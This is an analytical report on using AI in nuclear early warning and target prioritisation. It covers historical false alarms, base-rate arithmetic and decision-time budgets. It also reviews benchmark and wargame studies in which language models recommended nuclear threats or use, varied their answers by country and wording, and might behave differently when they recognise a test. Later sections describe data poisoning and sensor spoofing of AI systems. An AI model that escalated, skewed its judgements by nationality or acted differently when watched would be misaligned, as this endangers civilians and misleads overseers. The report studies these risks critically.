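In two of the four serious cases, the sensors detected a real object but the system drew the wrong conclusion from its path. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit, and the system reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, at four in the morning, an experience he found "chilling" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the early track of one was consistent with an impact in the United States.

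On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack got into the live warning display. It appeared at the same time on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

Robert Gates, later secretary of defence, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive links this story to the November alarm, though one of its later postings gives the number of missiles on the screens as 1,400. NORAD officers told Senator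 Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, but if so, their doubts took some time to reach the White House.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. Investigators blamed a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with 2s at random.

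Staff at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they had three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. Modern fusion software could remove two of these clues. If every post received the same merged picture, they would all see the same thing. A program built to find plausible missile tracks in messy data might also turn random numbers into a plausible attack. Officers could still catch the error by seeing that the sensors had detected nothing, but only if they could look at the sensor data directly.

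The simulated attack of November 1979 was probably harder to recognise as false from its pattern, because it was designed to resemble a real one. Separate sensor data mattered more there.

After the June alarms, NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added an alert that would sound whenever it sent an attack warning. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to check NORAD's warnings against direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater also recommended separating the job of deciding whether an attack was under way from that of responding to it. Using one automated assessment both to issue warnings and to rank targets would weaken that separation, even if different officers still did the two jobs.

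GAO judged that the November and June failures were preventable. It was less hopeful about preventing sensor misreadings, "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions". GAO testified in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the causes of the earlier alarms but that false events had not stopped.

These cases involved ordinary computer faults and sensor errors from more than 40 years ago, so they cannot be used to estimate a modern system's false-alarm rate. Officials and scholars also disagree about how reassuring the cases are about human judgement. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more false alerts, but said that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incidents, argued that the same errors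 might have had much more serious consequences if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Odom wanted to rely less on warning altogether. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he argued against launching missiles rapidly on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough".

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five land-based missiles, and it rated its confidence as "highest". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer responsible for alerting the leadership, reported a malfunction instead.

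Horowitz and colleagues take this account from interviews that Petrov gave years later, so it is weaker evidence than the American documents. It does illustrate how a display can present a conclusion in place of a measurement. The satellite had detected a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that if the screen had displayed "flash", the officer would have had to work out what it meant, which takes longer but leaves the uncertainty visible. The "highest" confidence rating also did not reflect the base rate, and may have meant only that the signal closely matched the pattern the system was designed to detect.

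Petrov later put the chance of a real attack at 50%. Another officer with the same estimate might well have reported an attack. One good decision cannot show how often people would overrule a machine that reports high confidence. Experiments provide better evidence on that question.

### No attacks to learn from

Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on what reliably indicates an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack, so experts who write rules for a program have to guess the signs. A program trained on data could still learn what normal activity looks like and report departures from it. That would help intelligence agencies search large amounts of data, but unusual activity is only weak evidence that a country is preparing to attack.

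More surveillance would not necessarily prevent wrong assessments. A country that readies its missiles to strike first can look the same as one that readies them because it fears being struck. Its leader may also not have decided yet whether to strike, in which case there is no decision for sensors to detect.

The lack of attacks also makes it impossible to check the detector's 99% catch rate against real cases. That number could come only from simulations, exercises or expert opinion. Developers can measure false alarms in peacetime, but very low rates take too long to measure. By a standard statistical rule, a detector must run for about 3,000 independent days, or more than eight years, without a false alarm before developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one day in a thousand. It would take more than 8,000 years to show in the same way that two detectors raise a joint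 false alarm less than once in a million days. Engineers would have to support the 91% figure by showing from the system's design that nothing could mislead both detectors at once.

### RYaN and the numbers from another war

The Soviet Union tried to work around the lack of data with a computer model. According to a CIA historical study (1997), Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to watch for American preparations for a surprise attack. Their collection programme was called RYAN (also RYaN or VRYAN), after the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The KGB also used the name for a computer model of the balance of power that it had begun developing in the mid-1970s.

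*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a partly declassified American review, gives the best public account of the model. The model reportedly had a database of 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic strength. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data. The model set the combined power of the United States at a fixed 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, preferred 70, and treated 40 as a critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, received reports once a month.

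Its designers had no nuclear war to learn from, so they reportedly chose the elements from factors they believed had decided the Second World War. The result also depended on thousands of weights that somebody had to choose. An error of about 11% would have been enough to move the Soviet score from 45 to the critical 40.

The model's estimate of Soviet weakness may nevertheless have been accurate. The review cites American simulations suggesting that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required. The larger problem was the KGB analysts' premise that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model could measure superiority, however imperfectly, but it could not test that premise. Software that ranks foreign missile bases by "threat" could likewise score an opponent's capabilities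 and present the result as a measure of the opponent's intentions.

It is uncertain how much the model mattered. Horowitz and colleagues argue that intelligence officers sent in information that matched the leaders' fears, and that the model's output then reinforced those fears. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the Soviet leadership's fear was genuine, and suspected that a numerical model appealed to leaders who had mostly trained as engineers. But it called the model's influence on the Politburo "not clear" and found no evidence of contingency plans based on its scores. One sentence in the released copy of the board's report mentions a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed its opening words, so readers cannot tell who made the claim or how seriously the board took it.

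The same review criticised American analysts for the opposite error. In 1984 they dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda with more certainty than the evidence allowed. The board wanted analysts to weigh both how likely each explanation was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. A threat score that reports only likelihood leaves out that danger.

### Decoys and tampering

The calculations so far cover only accidental errors, but an opponent can also cause errors deliberately, at a time of its choosing. It might put out dummy launchers so that the software ranks them as targets, or move real launchers in ways the software has learned to ignore. Developers cannot train a program to recognise an opponent's wartime deceptions if they have never seen them.

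An opponent could also attack the software by altering sensor inputs (spoofing) or corrupting training data (data poisoning). Horowitz and colleagues warn that a spoofed neural network can be wrong with high confidence. Training on spoofed examples helped somewhat, but in 2019 they knew of no full solution. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues add that an attacker could tamper with data on its way into the system. They warn that poisoned data could cause inadvertent escalation, or paralysis, since leaders who suspect tampering may not believe a true warning. Their evidence comes from interviews, panel discussions and a tabletop exercise, so it identifies possible attacks but not how often they would succeed.

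Dual phenomenology also offers some protection against deception. To fake a missile attack, an opponent would have to imitate both the heat of a launch and the radar track of a warhead, and make the two match. But if one program merged the data, the opponent would need to compromise only that program. In the invented example, even ten successful deceptions in 100,000 days would reduce the chance that a double alarm was real from 91% to about 9%.

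### What Rhombus's record can show

Rhombus Power sells prediction software to governments, including the United States Air Force. The New Republic reports that its Ambient system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 25,000 of them, about 78%, were accurate. General Stanley McChrystal, a former American commander in Afghanistan who advises the company, has written that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American security agencies did.

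The 78% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Rhombus was predicting. In the invented example, a program that reported every morning that nobody was preparing a nuclear attack would be right on 99.999% of days but would miss every attack. But 78% could be impressive if Rhombus was predicting events that usually surprise people.

Overall accuracy also combines catching real events with correctly raising no alarm when nothing happens. Suppose that Rhombus's software had a 78% success rate at both and looked for attack preparations that occur on 1 day in 100,000. Only about 1 in 28,000 of its alarms would be real. There is no evidence that the company uses its software this way, and it could perform much better or worse at nuclear warning. A buyer would need separate counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct non-alarms for each kind of event, and would need to know who decided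 which predictions had come true. The Ukraine prediction is a single hit, and its value as evidence depends on how many invasions the software predicted that never happened.

### The case for fewer false alarms

Because most alarms would be false, software that could reliably dismiss false ones would be very useful. Suppose a program examined every alarm from the original detector, removed 90% of the false ones and kept 99% of the real ones. The chance that a remaining alarm was real would rise from about 1% to about 9%. If the program removed 99.9% of the false ones instead, it would help as much as the fully independent second detector.

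*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways to build such a filter. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the United States Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or detect signs of a fault in a sensor's readings. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

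Some of the historical alarms support this argument. NORAD already tracked objects in orbit and predicted when they would fall, so software that compared the Oregon radar's detection with those predictions might have identified the old rocket in October 1979. A check for faulty equipment might have caught the random 2s of June 1980, and NORAD's repairs included automatic error checks on its messages. People miss things when they have too much data to examine, so leaving all the sorting to them also causes errors.

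The lack of training data is a smaller obstacle to detecting a launch than to predicting an attack. Militaries have recorded many missile tests, and a huge number of heat sources and radar echoes that were not missiles. Developers can use these records to train software to tell missiles from other signals, then test it on new cases. Agahi accepts that AI may be good at detecting launches, but doubts that it will have the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a real threat. The software could have dismissed the rocket over Oregon, but the Soviet training launch of March 1980 was a real missile launch, so detecting it correctly would not have shown whether it was a threat.

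The risk of error also depends on how designers connect the software to the existing sensors. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) sees the most benefit where AI has a narrow task and other systems can do the same job if it fails. She also warns that current models can mistake a harmless signal for a missile or overlook a real one. A filter that runs alongside the sensors can add an independent check, but one that sits between the sensors and the officers can hide a real attack. It may also prevent officers from checking the sensors directly, which is how they caught the errors of 1979 and 1980.

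According to The New Republic, Rhombus officials told Politico that the company's analysis had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. Ruling out a threat in this way would be a valuable use of AI, and a program that combined many sources might well do it better than a few analysts looking at satellite photographs. But the account comes from the company, and it does not establish that anyone was about to misread the activity. To judge how reliably the software rules out threats, outsiders would also need to know how often it has wrongly called activity harmless.

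## Do language models asked for advice lean towards escalation?

When researchers ask language models what a country should do in a nuclear crisis, the models most often advise against escalating. They almost never recommend using nuclear weapons. They recommend nuclear threats more often than nuclear use, and they frequently change their answer when asked the same question again. In simulated crises that last many turns, models have crossed nuclear thresholds in nearly every game, but the rules of those games rewarded the side that escalated further.

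None of these experiments tested software that ranks targets. They matter for target lists because a language model that wrote threat assessments or suggested options could show the same tendencies.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing an AI adviser. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Scale AI announced the benchmark on 3 December in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). The company has an interest in the subject because it has also worked on military decision systems for the US government, but both it and the researchers oppose letting AI make nuclear decisions.

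Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers put different countries into each scenario and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. They told each model that it was an adviser on nuclear decision-making. In the escalation scenarios, it had to pick one of five options, shown in a new random order each time: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

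In one scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. When the researchers cast the United States as the victim and China as the attacker, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat. Its stated reasoning was that the losses endangered America's second-strike capability, but that a nuclear first strike would be disproportionate.

The first three columns below show how often each model chose an option in the escalation scenarios. The last two show how consistently each model answered when the researchers repeated a prompt.

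| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
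| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

Every model chose "no escalation" more often than any other single option. The two nuclear options together made up 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers. Random choice would have produced a nuclear option 40% of the time, so the models do avoid them. The researchers collected no human answers to the same questions, so it is unknown whether the models avoid nuclear options as much as people would.

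Individual models are also hard to classify as hawkish or dovish. Gemini chose both "no escalation" and "nuclear use" more often than any other model. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A good result on crisis advice is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a different task, such as scoring the threat from a missile base.

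### Which country, and which words

Changing which country the model advised had a larger effect than adding alarming sentences. The average share of nuclear answers across the models was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and just under 10% for the United States. GLM's share rose from 13% when it advised the United States to 55% when it advised North Korea.

Some of the differences between countries may reflect sound advice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some of the models' answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore don't call the differences bias.

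The benchmark tested advice to North Korea rather than predictions about it, but if a model made the same association when assessing threats, it would rate North Korean sites as more dangerous before it processed any information about the current crisis. That could be a reasonable starting point, but if planners had already given those sites a high score because they were North Korean, the ranking would count the country's reputation twice.

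The researchers also added pairs of sentences to the escalation scenarios, one stating that the situation threatened the country's survival and the other raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. When it mentioned a tactical strike, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly, by 5.4 points. The two sentences always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

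The fixed menu might itself push models towards force, because four of its five options escalate. To check, the researchers repeated a small sample of prompts with a "none of the above" option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects. When they did, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

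Two reviewers compared these 40 proposals with the answers the same models had usually given before. In 28 cases, at least one reviewer thought the proposal matched the usual answer. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. The menu probably did not create most of the escalation, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

### What inconsistent answers would do to a target list

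All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11%, its answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear option.

Some of this inconsistency arises because the researchers shuffled the options between runs and used a setting that lets a model vary its answers. A military system could use a setting that reduces this variation, though the results of the business assistant that Nilayam and Nayak tested still varied under settings meant to keep them constant.

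Even a small amount of randomness matters if software regenerates a target-priority list every few minutes. In an invented example, a model wrongly rates a quiet missile base as a high threat in one run out of ten, and the software runs it every five minutes on the same evidence. If the runs are independent, the base has a 72% chance of getting a high rating at least once in an hour, and it will get about 29 high ratings a day. Each time, the base could move up the list and then back down, although nothing has happened there.

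Running the model five times per update and taking the majority answer would cut the chance of a wrong rating from 10% to about 0.9% per update, or two or three wrong ratings a day. But a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, and it can make the wrong rating look more reliable because all five runs agree. Gemini was the most consistent model in the benchmark's escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

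Designers could instead update the rating only when new evidence arrives. The list would then stay the same between reports, but each new report would trigger a fresh and partly random answer. An officer who saw a base rise ten places after a report would not know whether the report or chance had moved it. The software could help by rerunning the model on the old evidence and showing how much the ranking changes by chance.

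### Payne's simulated crises

A test that asks a model a single question leaves out the opponent's response. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

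The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Once a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, to represent an accident. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
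|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out nuclear war in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it in two, both times because the accident rule escalated its less extreme choice.

Public accounts of the study often quote a figure of 95% but apply it to different things. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, writes that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulated conflicts. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for signals and threats. Payne gives 95% both for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for the share in which at least one side reached the level of tactical use. The second count includes every action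 above that level, two of which are threats to launch a strategic strike, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike could be below 95%.

GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much more when games had a deadline. In games without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and never won. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won 75% of them. Claude escalated about as far in both kinds of game. A model that looks restrained in a slow crisis could therefore give very different advice when time is short.

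However, the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would destroy the regime. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

The scoring also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models did not see the numbers behind the actions, but they saw the results of earlier turns. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have made the models averse to giving in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler possibility is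 that the scoring made conceding a bad move.

Two earlier studies raised the same concern. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five older models ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the human comparison that Payne's games and the benchmark lack. It gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts and to simulated players run by language models. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Because the game had no nuclear options, it does not show how experts and models would compare on a nuclear decision.

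### One model, three very different results

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also tested GPT-5.2. Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win and that launching guaranteed victory. In one version, the country would win without launching, but GPT-5.2 still recommended a launch in all 30 English runs.

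GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers to the benchmark's escalation questions, but reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% of Payne's games. The many chances to escalate in a game explain little of this gap. If the model had chosen nuclear use at its benchmark rate on every turn of a typical 16-turn game, it would have done so in about 0.2% of games. The differences in goals, rules and wording must account for most of the rest.

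Small changes of wording also had large effects in Touchent's experiment. In the version where the launch was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. The rate for the English prompt rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction telling the model to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37% when the instruction specified Japanese instead. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language.

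A military system would have long instructions that its developers wrote for other reasons, such as keeping reports short or using standard terms. Any of these instructions might unintentionally change the advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as a whole, with its own instructions, documents and tools, because it may behave differently from the model on its own.

### How far the results apply to a real crisis

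The benchmark's scenarios are a few sentences long, while a real staff would have thousands of reports, many of them contradictory. The added uncertainty might make a model's advice more cautious, or the added signs of danger might make it more escalatory. A model could also recommend gathering more information or sending the other side a private message, options the benchmark did not offer. In all these experiments the model's answer was final, but officers could question or reject it. How well they would do so depends partly on how much they trust the model, which experiments with people can measure better.

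Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences, and did not mention a simulation. Touchent called the task an academic game, because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. A model that treats the task as a game may launch more readily than in a real crisis, while one that detects signs of a safety test may be more careful than in real use. Because these effects work in opposite directions, readers cannot assume that real advice would be milder than the test results.

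League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame with AI players for two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They argue that researchers do not yet know what causes the escalation. The right safeguards depend on the cause. If it is a game's scoring, better rules would fix the problem, but if it is the models' training text, escalation could reappear in an adviser that is not playing for a score.

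Newer versions have replaced many of the models in these studies. Payne used Claude Sonnet 4, Jensen and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5, and Touchent used Sonnet 4.6. The experiments had different designs, so comparing them cannot show whether newer versions are more or less inclined to escalate.

Fitoussi (2026) informally tested a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. The model had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of its country's civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. It struck in 27 of 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were Chinese and in none when they were American. When it played both countries in the same confrontation, it struck China 10 times out of 12 as the United States, but never struck the United States as China.

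The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed it only weakly. The test was a personal project and used a question about a conventional strike, so it is not direct evidence about nuclear advice. The results suggest that country names can still change a recent model's answers, and that testing one model in a family is not enough.

Governments are buying language models before these questions are settled. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's xAI had signed an agreement to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. The article does not connect Grok with nuclear planning.

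### The case for using models to study escalation

Some analysts think that refusing to use these models would also be risky. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, opposes giving AI authority over targets or military action, but wants planners to use it to estimate how an adversary would react to different strikes. In his example, which uses invented percentages, a model predicts China's response to a conventional attack on a naval base: a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20% of no response, and 12% of a nuclear strike on Guam or Hawaii. Commanders would treat such estimates as one input among several.

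Peters argues that if models can predict an adversary's behaviour better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. But it is hard to establish that they can, because there has never been a nuclear war between major powers to check forecasts against. In Payne's games, the models' forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move between 51% and 66% of the time, on a scale that ran from −95 to 1,000. They also failed at some of the most important moments. In two games with deadlines, Gemini predicted a much milder move just before GPT-5.2 made the choice that ended in all-out nuclear war. The models were also predicting other language models, which may be easier or harder to predict than human leaders.

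A percentage like those in Peters's example could also depend heavily on which model produced it. On identical benchmark scenarios, GLM chose nuclear options nearly three times as often as ERNIE. If planners turned the frequency of a model's answers into a probability, the result would depend on the model at least as much as on China.

Leo Keay makes a more modest case in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. He thinks models are useful for mapping how a crisis could unfold, but not for predicting how it will. He criticises abstract simulations such as Payne's, and instead provides a model with doctrine, historical cases and detailed scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. He runs each simulation hundreds of times under different conditions.

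In Keay's simulations, a country usually used nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose a conventional war, not when the state was about to collapse. The strikes were often limited, and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Payne's results are partly consistent with this, since a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in only one of 21 games. Keay also reports that exercises with human players supported his findings. This support is weaker than it seems because he built lessons from such exercises into the simulations, so the model may have repeated what the human players had already concluded.

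Inconsistent answers are less of a problem for Keay's purpose than for a target list. An analyst who wants to see many possible paths can learn from a model that answers differently on different runs, and one surprising answer in a hundred may point to a danger the staff had missed. That variation doesn't help an officer who needs to know which target is most urgent. The evidence therefore supports using models to explore scenarios before a crisis more strongly than using them to generate live recommendations during one.

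Models may also be useful as opponents in training. In NSI's exercise *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a Russian side run by AI kept up enough pressure on people playing NATO members to affect their decisions. This does not establish that Russia would act the same way.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects even to using such games for planning unless their designers can supply a safety case, a documented argument for safe use that others can audit. One worry is that a language model may decide both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. Rivera and colleagues' simulation worked partly this way, because a language model summarised the consequences of each turn. If that model tended to describe ambiguous moves as hostile, the players would respond to hostility that it had introduced. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to look for failures in AI systems that might influence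 decisions. For a program that helps rank nuclear targets, this could mean running the same crisis hundreds of times with slightly different wording and recording how often the top of the list changed.

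## Does automated prioritisation leave leaders less time to decide?

Automated prioritisation can leave leaders with more time to decide or less, depending on what sets their deadline and whether anyone moves it once the staff can work faster.

U.S. Strategic Command said in 2026 that it uses AI to "expand decision space". Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI could find patterns in early-warning data faster than people can, which would give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis. Critics counter that AI shortens decision time. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the State Department, that AI could raise nuclear risk by giving leaders less time to decide or lower it by giving them more.

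"Decision space" is less precise than "decision time", since it could also mean more options or a clearer understanding of the situation. Admiral Correll's phrase "accelerate decision loops" describes staff working faster, which gives the leader more time only if the deadline stays the same.

### The time budget for an incoming missile

When a leader wants to launch before enemy warheads arrive, the available time is a subtraction:

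decision time = missile flight time − (detection + assessment + conferencing + sending the order)

Conferencing here means reaching the president, connecting the advisers and briefing them. Sending the order covers everything from the president's choice until the last land-based missile has left its silo.

Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, estimates in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* how long each step of the U.S. response to a Russian attack would take. In his timeline, a satellite detects a missile's hot exhaust about one minute after launch, and warning teams must report their confidence by minute 4. Officers then notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command finishes briefing the president by minute 10, and the president has until about minute 17 to choose. The order reaches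 the launch crews by minute 20, and they need two more minutes to authenticate it and prepare. The U.S. missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes, and the first Russian warheads could begin to explode at minute 27.

The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives a flight time of 15 minutes for missiles fired from submarines in forward positions. The table applies the equation to both cases, in minutes, on the assumption that the other steps take as long in a submarine attack as in Blair's timeline.

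| | Land-based missile | Missile from a forward-deployed submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 | 15 |
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 |
| Conferencing | 6 | 6 |
| Sending the order | 10 | 10 |
| **Decision time** | **7** | **−5** |

The negative number means that warheads would arrive before the last American missile could leave, even if the president chose instantly. The real margin may be a little better, because the silos are far inland and officers could skip steps. According to the Arms Control Association article, however, the procedure "on paper" leaves enough time.

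Other public estimates differ from Blair's mainly because they measure different intervals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that a president could have less than 20 minutes, counting from the detection of the launch. That interval is 16 minutes in Blair's timeline. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives a president under 10 minutes to choose, after a briefing that might last less than one minute. Estimates of how long the launch takes do conflict. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive has published, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision. If that is still right, it adds about three minutes to Blair's seven.

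Software that assessed an attack instantly would also add three minutes, and instant detection would add a fourth. Together they would increase the leader's time to decide from 7 minutes to 11, which is a large improvement. Faster detection and assessment could not add more than that, because people talking and missiles leaving their silos take up the other 16 minutes. In the submarine case, even with all four minutes added, the time available would still be one minute too short.

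In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that even perfect detection of a large missile attack would provide only "additional seconds or minutes". They saw some promise in shortening the briefing instead, using a display for nuclear crises similar to hurricane models. The Air Force was already developing such a tool in 2019.

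Software cannot speed up confirmation by ground radar, which in Blair's timeline detects the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, once they have flown far enough to come into view. A president who treats a warning as usable only after radar has confirmed it therefore has between two and seven minutes to decide. If a program reported very high confidence from satellite data alone, officers might stop waiting for the radar. That would save up to five minutes but abandon dual phenomenology, the requirement that two different types of sensor confirm an attack.

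The equation is more useful for weapons that current sensors miss. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast to go undetected for their whole flight, so any warning would be an improvement. Chambers and colleagues think extra minutes would help most in an attack on the president, who could leave the target area and would then have less reason to launch out of fear of being killed.

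They also object to timelines like Blair's, because in a real decision leaders would go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses, and launching would not be the default. The equation gives the longest a president could deliberate and still launch before impact, but this limit does not mean that a president must launch.

### Where faster planning would save hours

Reranking targets has little to do with these minutes. A president with seven minutes would choose from options that planners had already prepared, and nobody would rebuild those options while the missiles were in flight.

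Chambers and colleagues think a president is more likely to have to decide how to respond after an enemy has used a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. The pressure would then build over hours or days. Allies might lose confidence, or the enemy might reinforce its positions or fire again. Shanahan likewise writes that leaders may have minutes under launch on warning but days or weeks in other cases. With that much time, staff could adapt the prepared options to the situation, and a program that reranked targets could speed up that work.

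Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president has 12 hours before the situation gets much worse. The staff need one hour to assess it, seven to adapt the options and one to send orders, which leaves three hours to decide. If software cuts the seven hours to one, the president has nine hours to decide. This scenario is the most favourable to Strategic Command's claim, because the software saves hours.

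The gain in this example could easily disappear. If commanders see how fast the staff now work and ask for a decision within six hours, the president again has three hours to decide.

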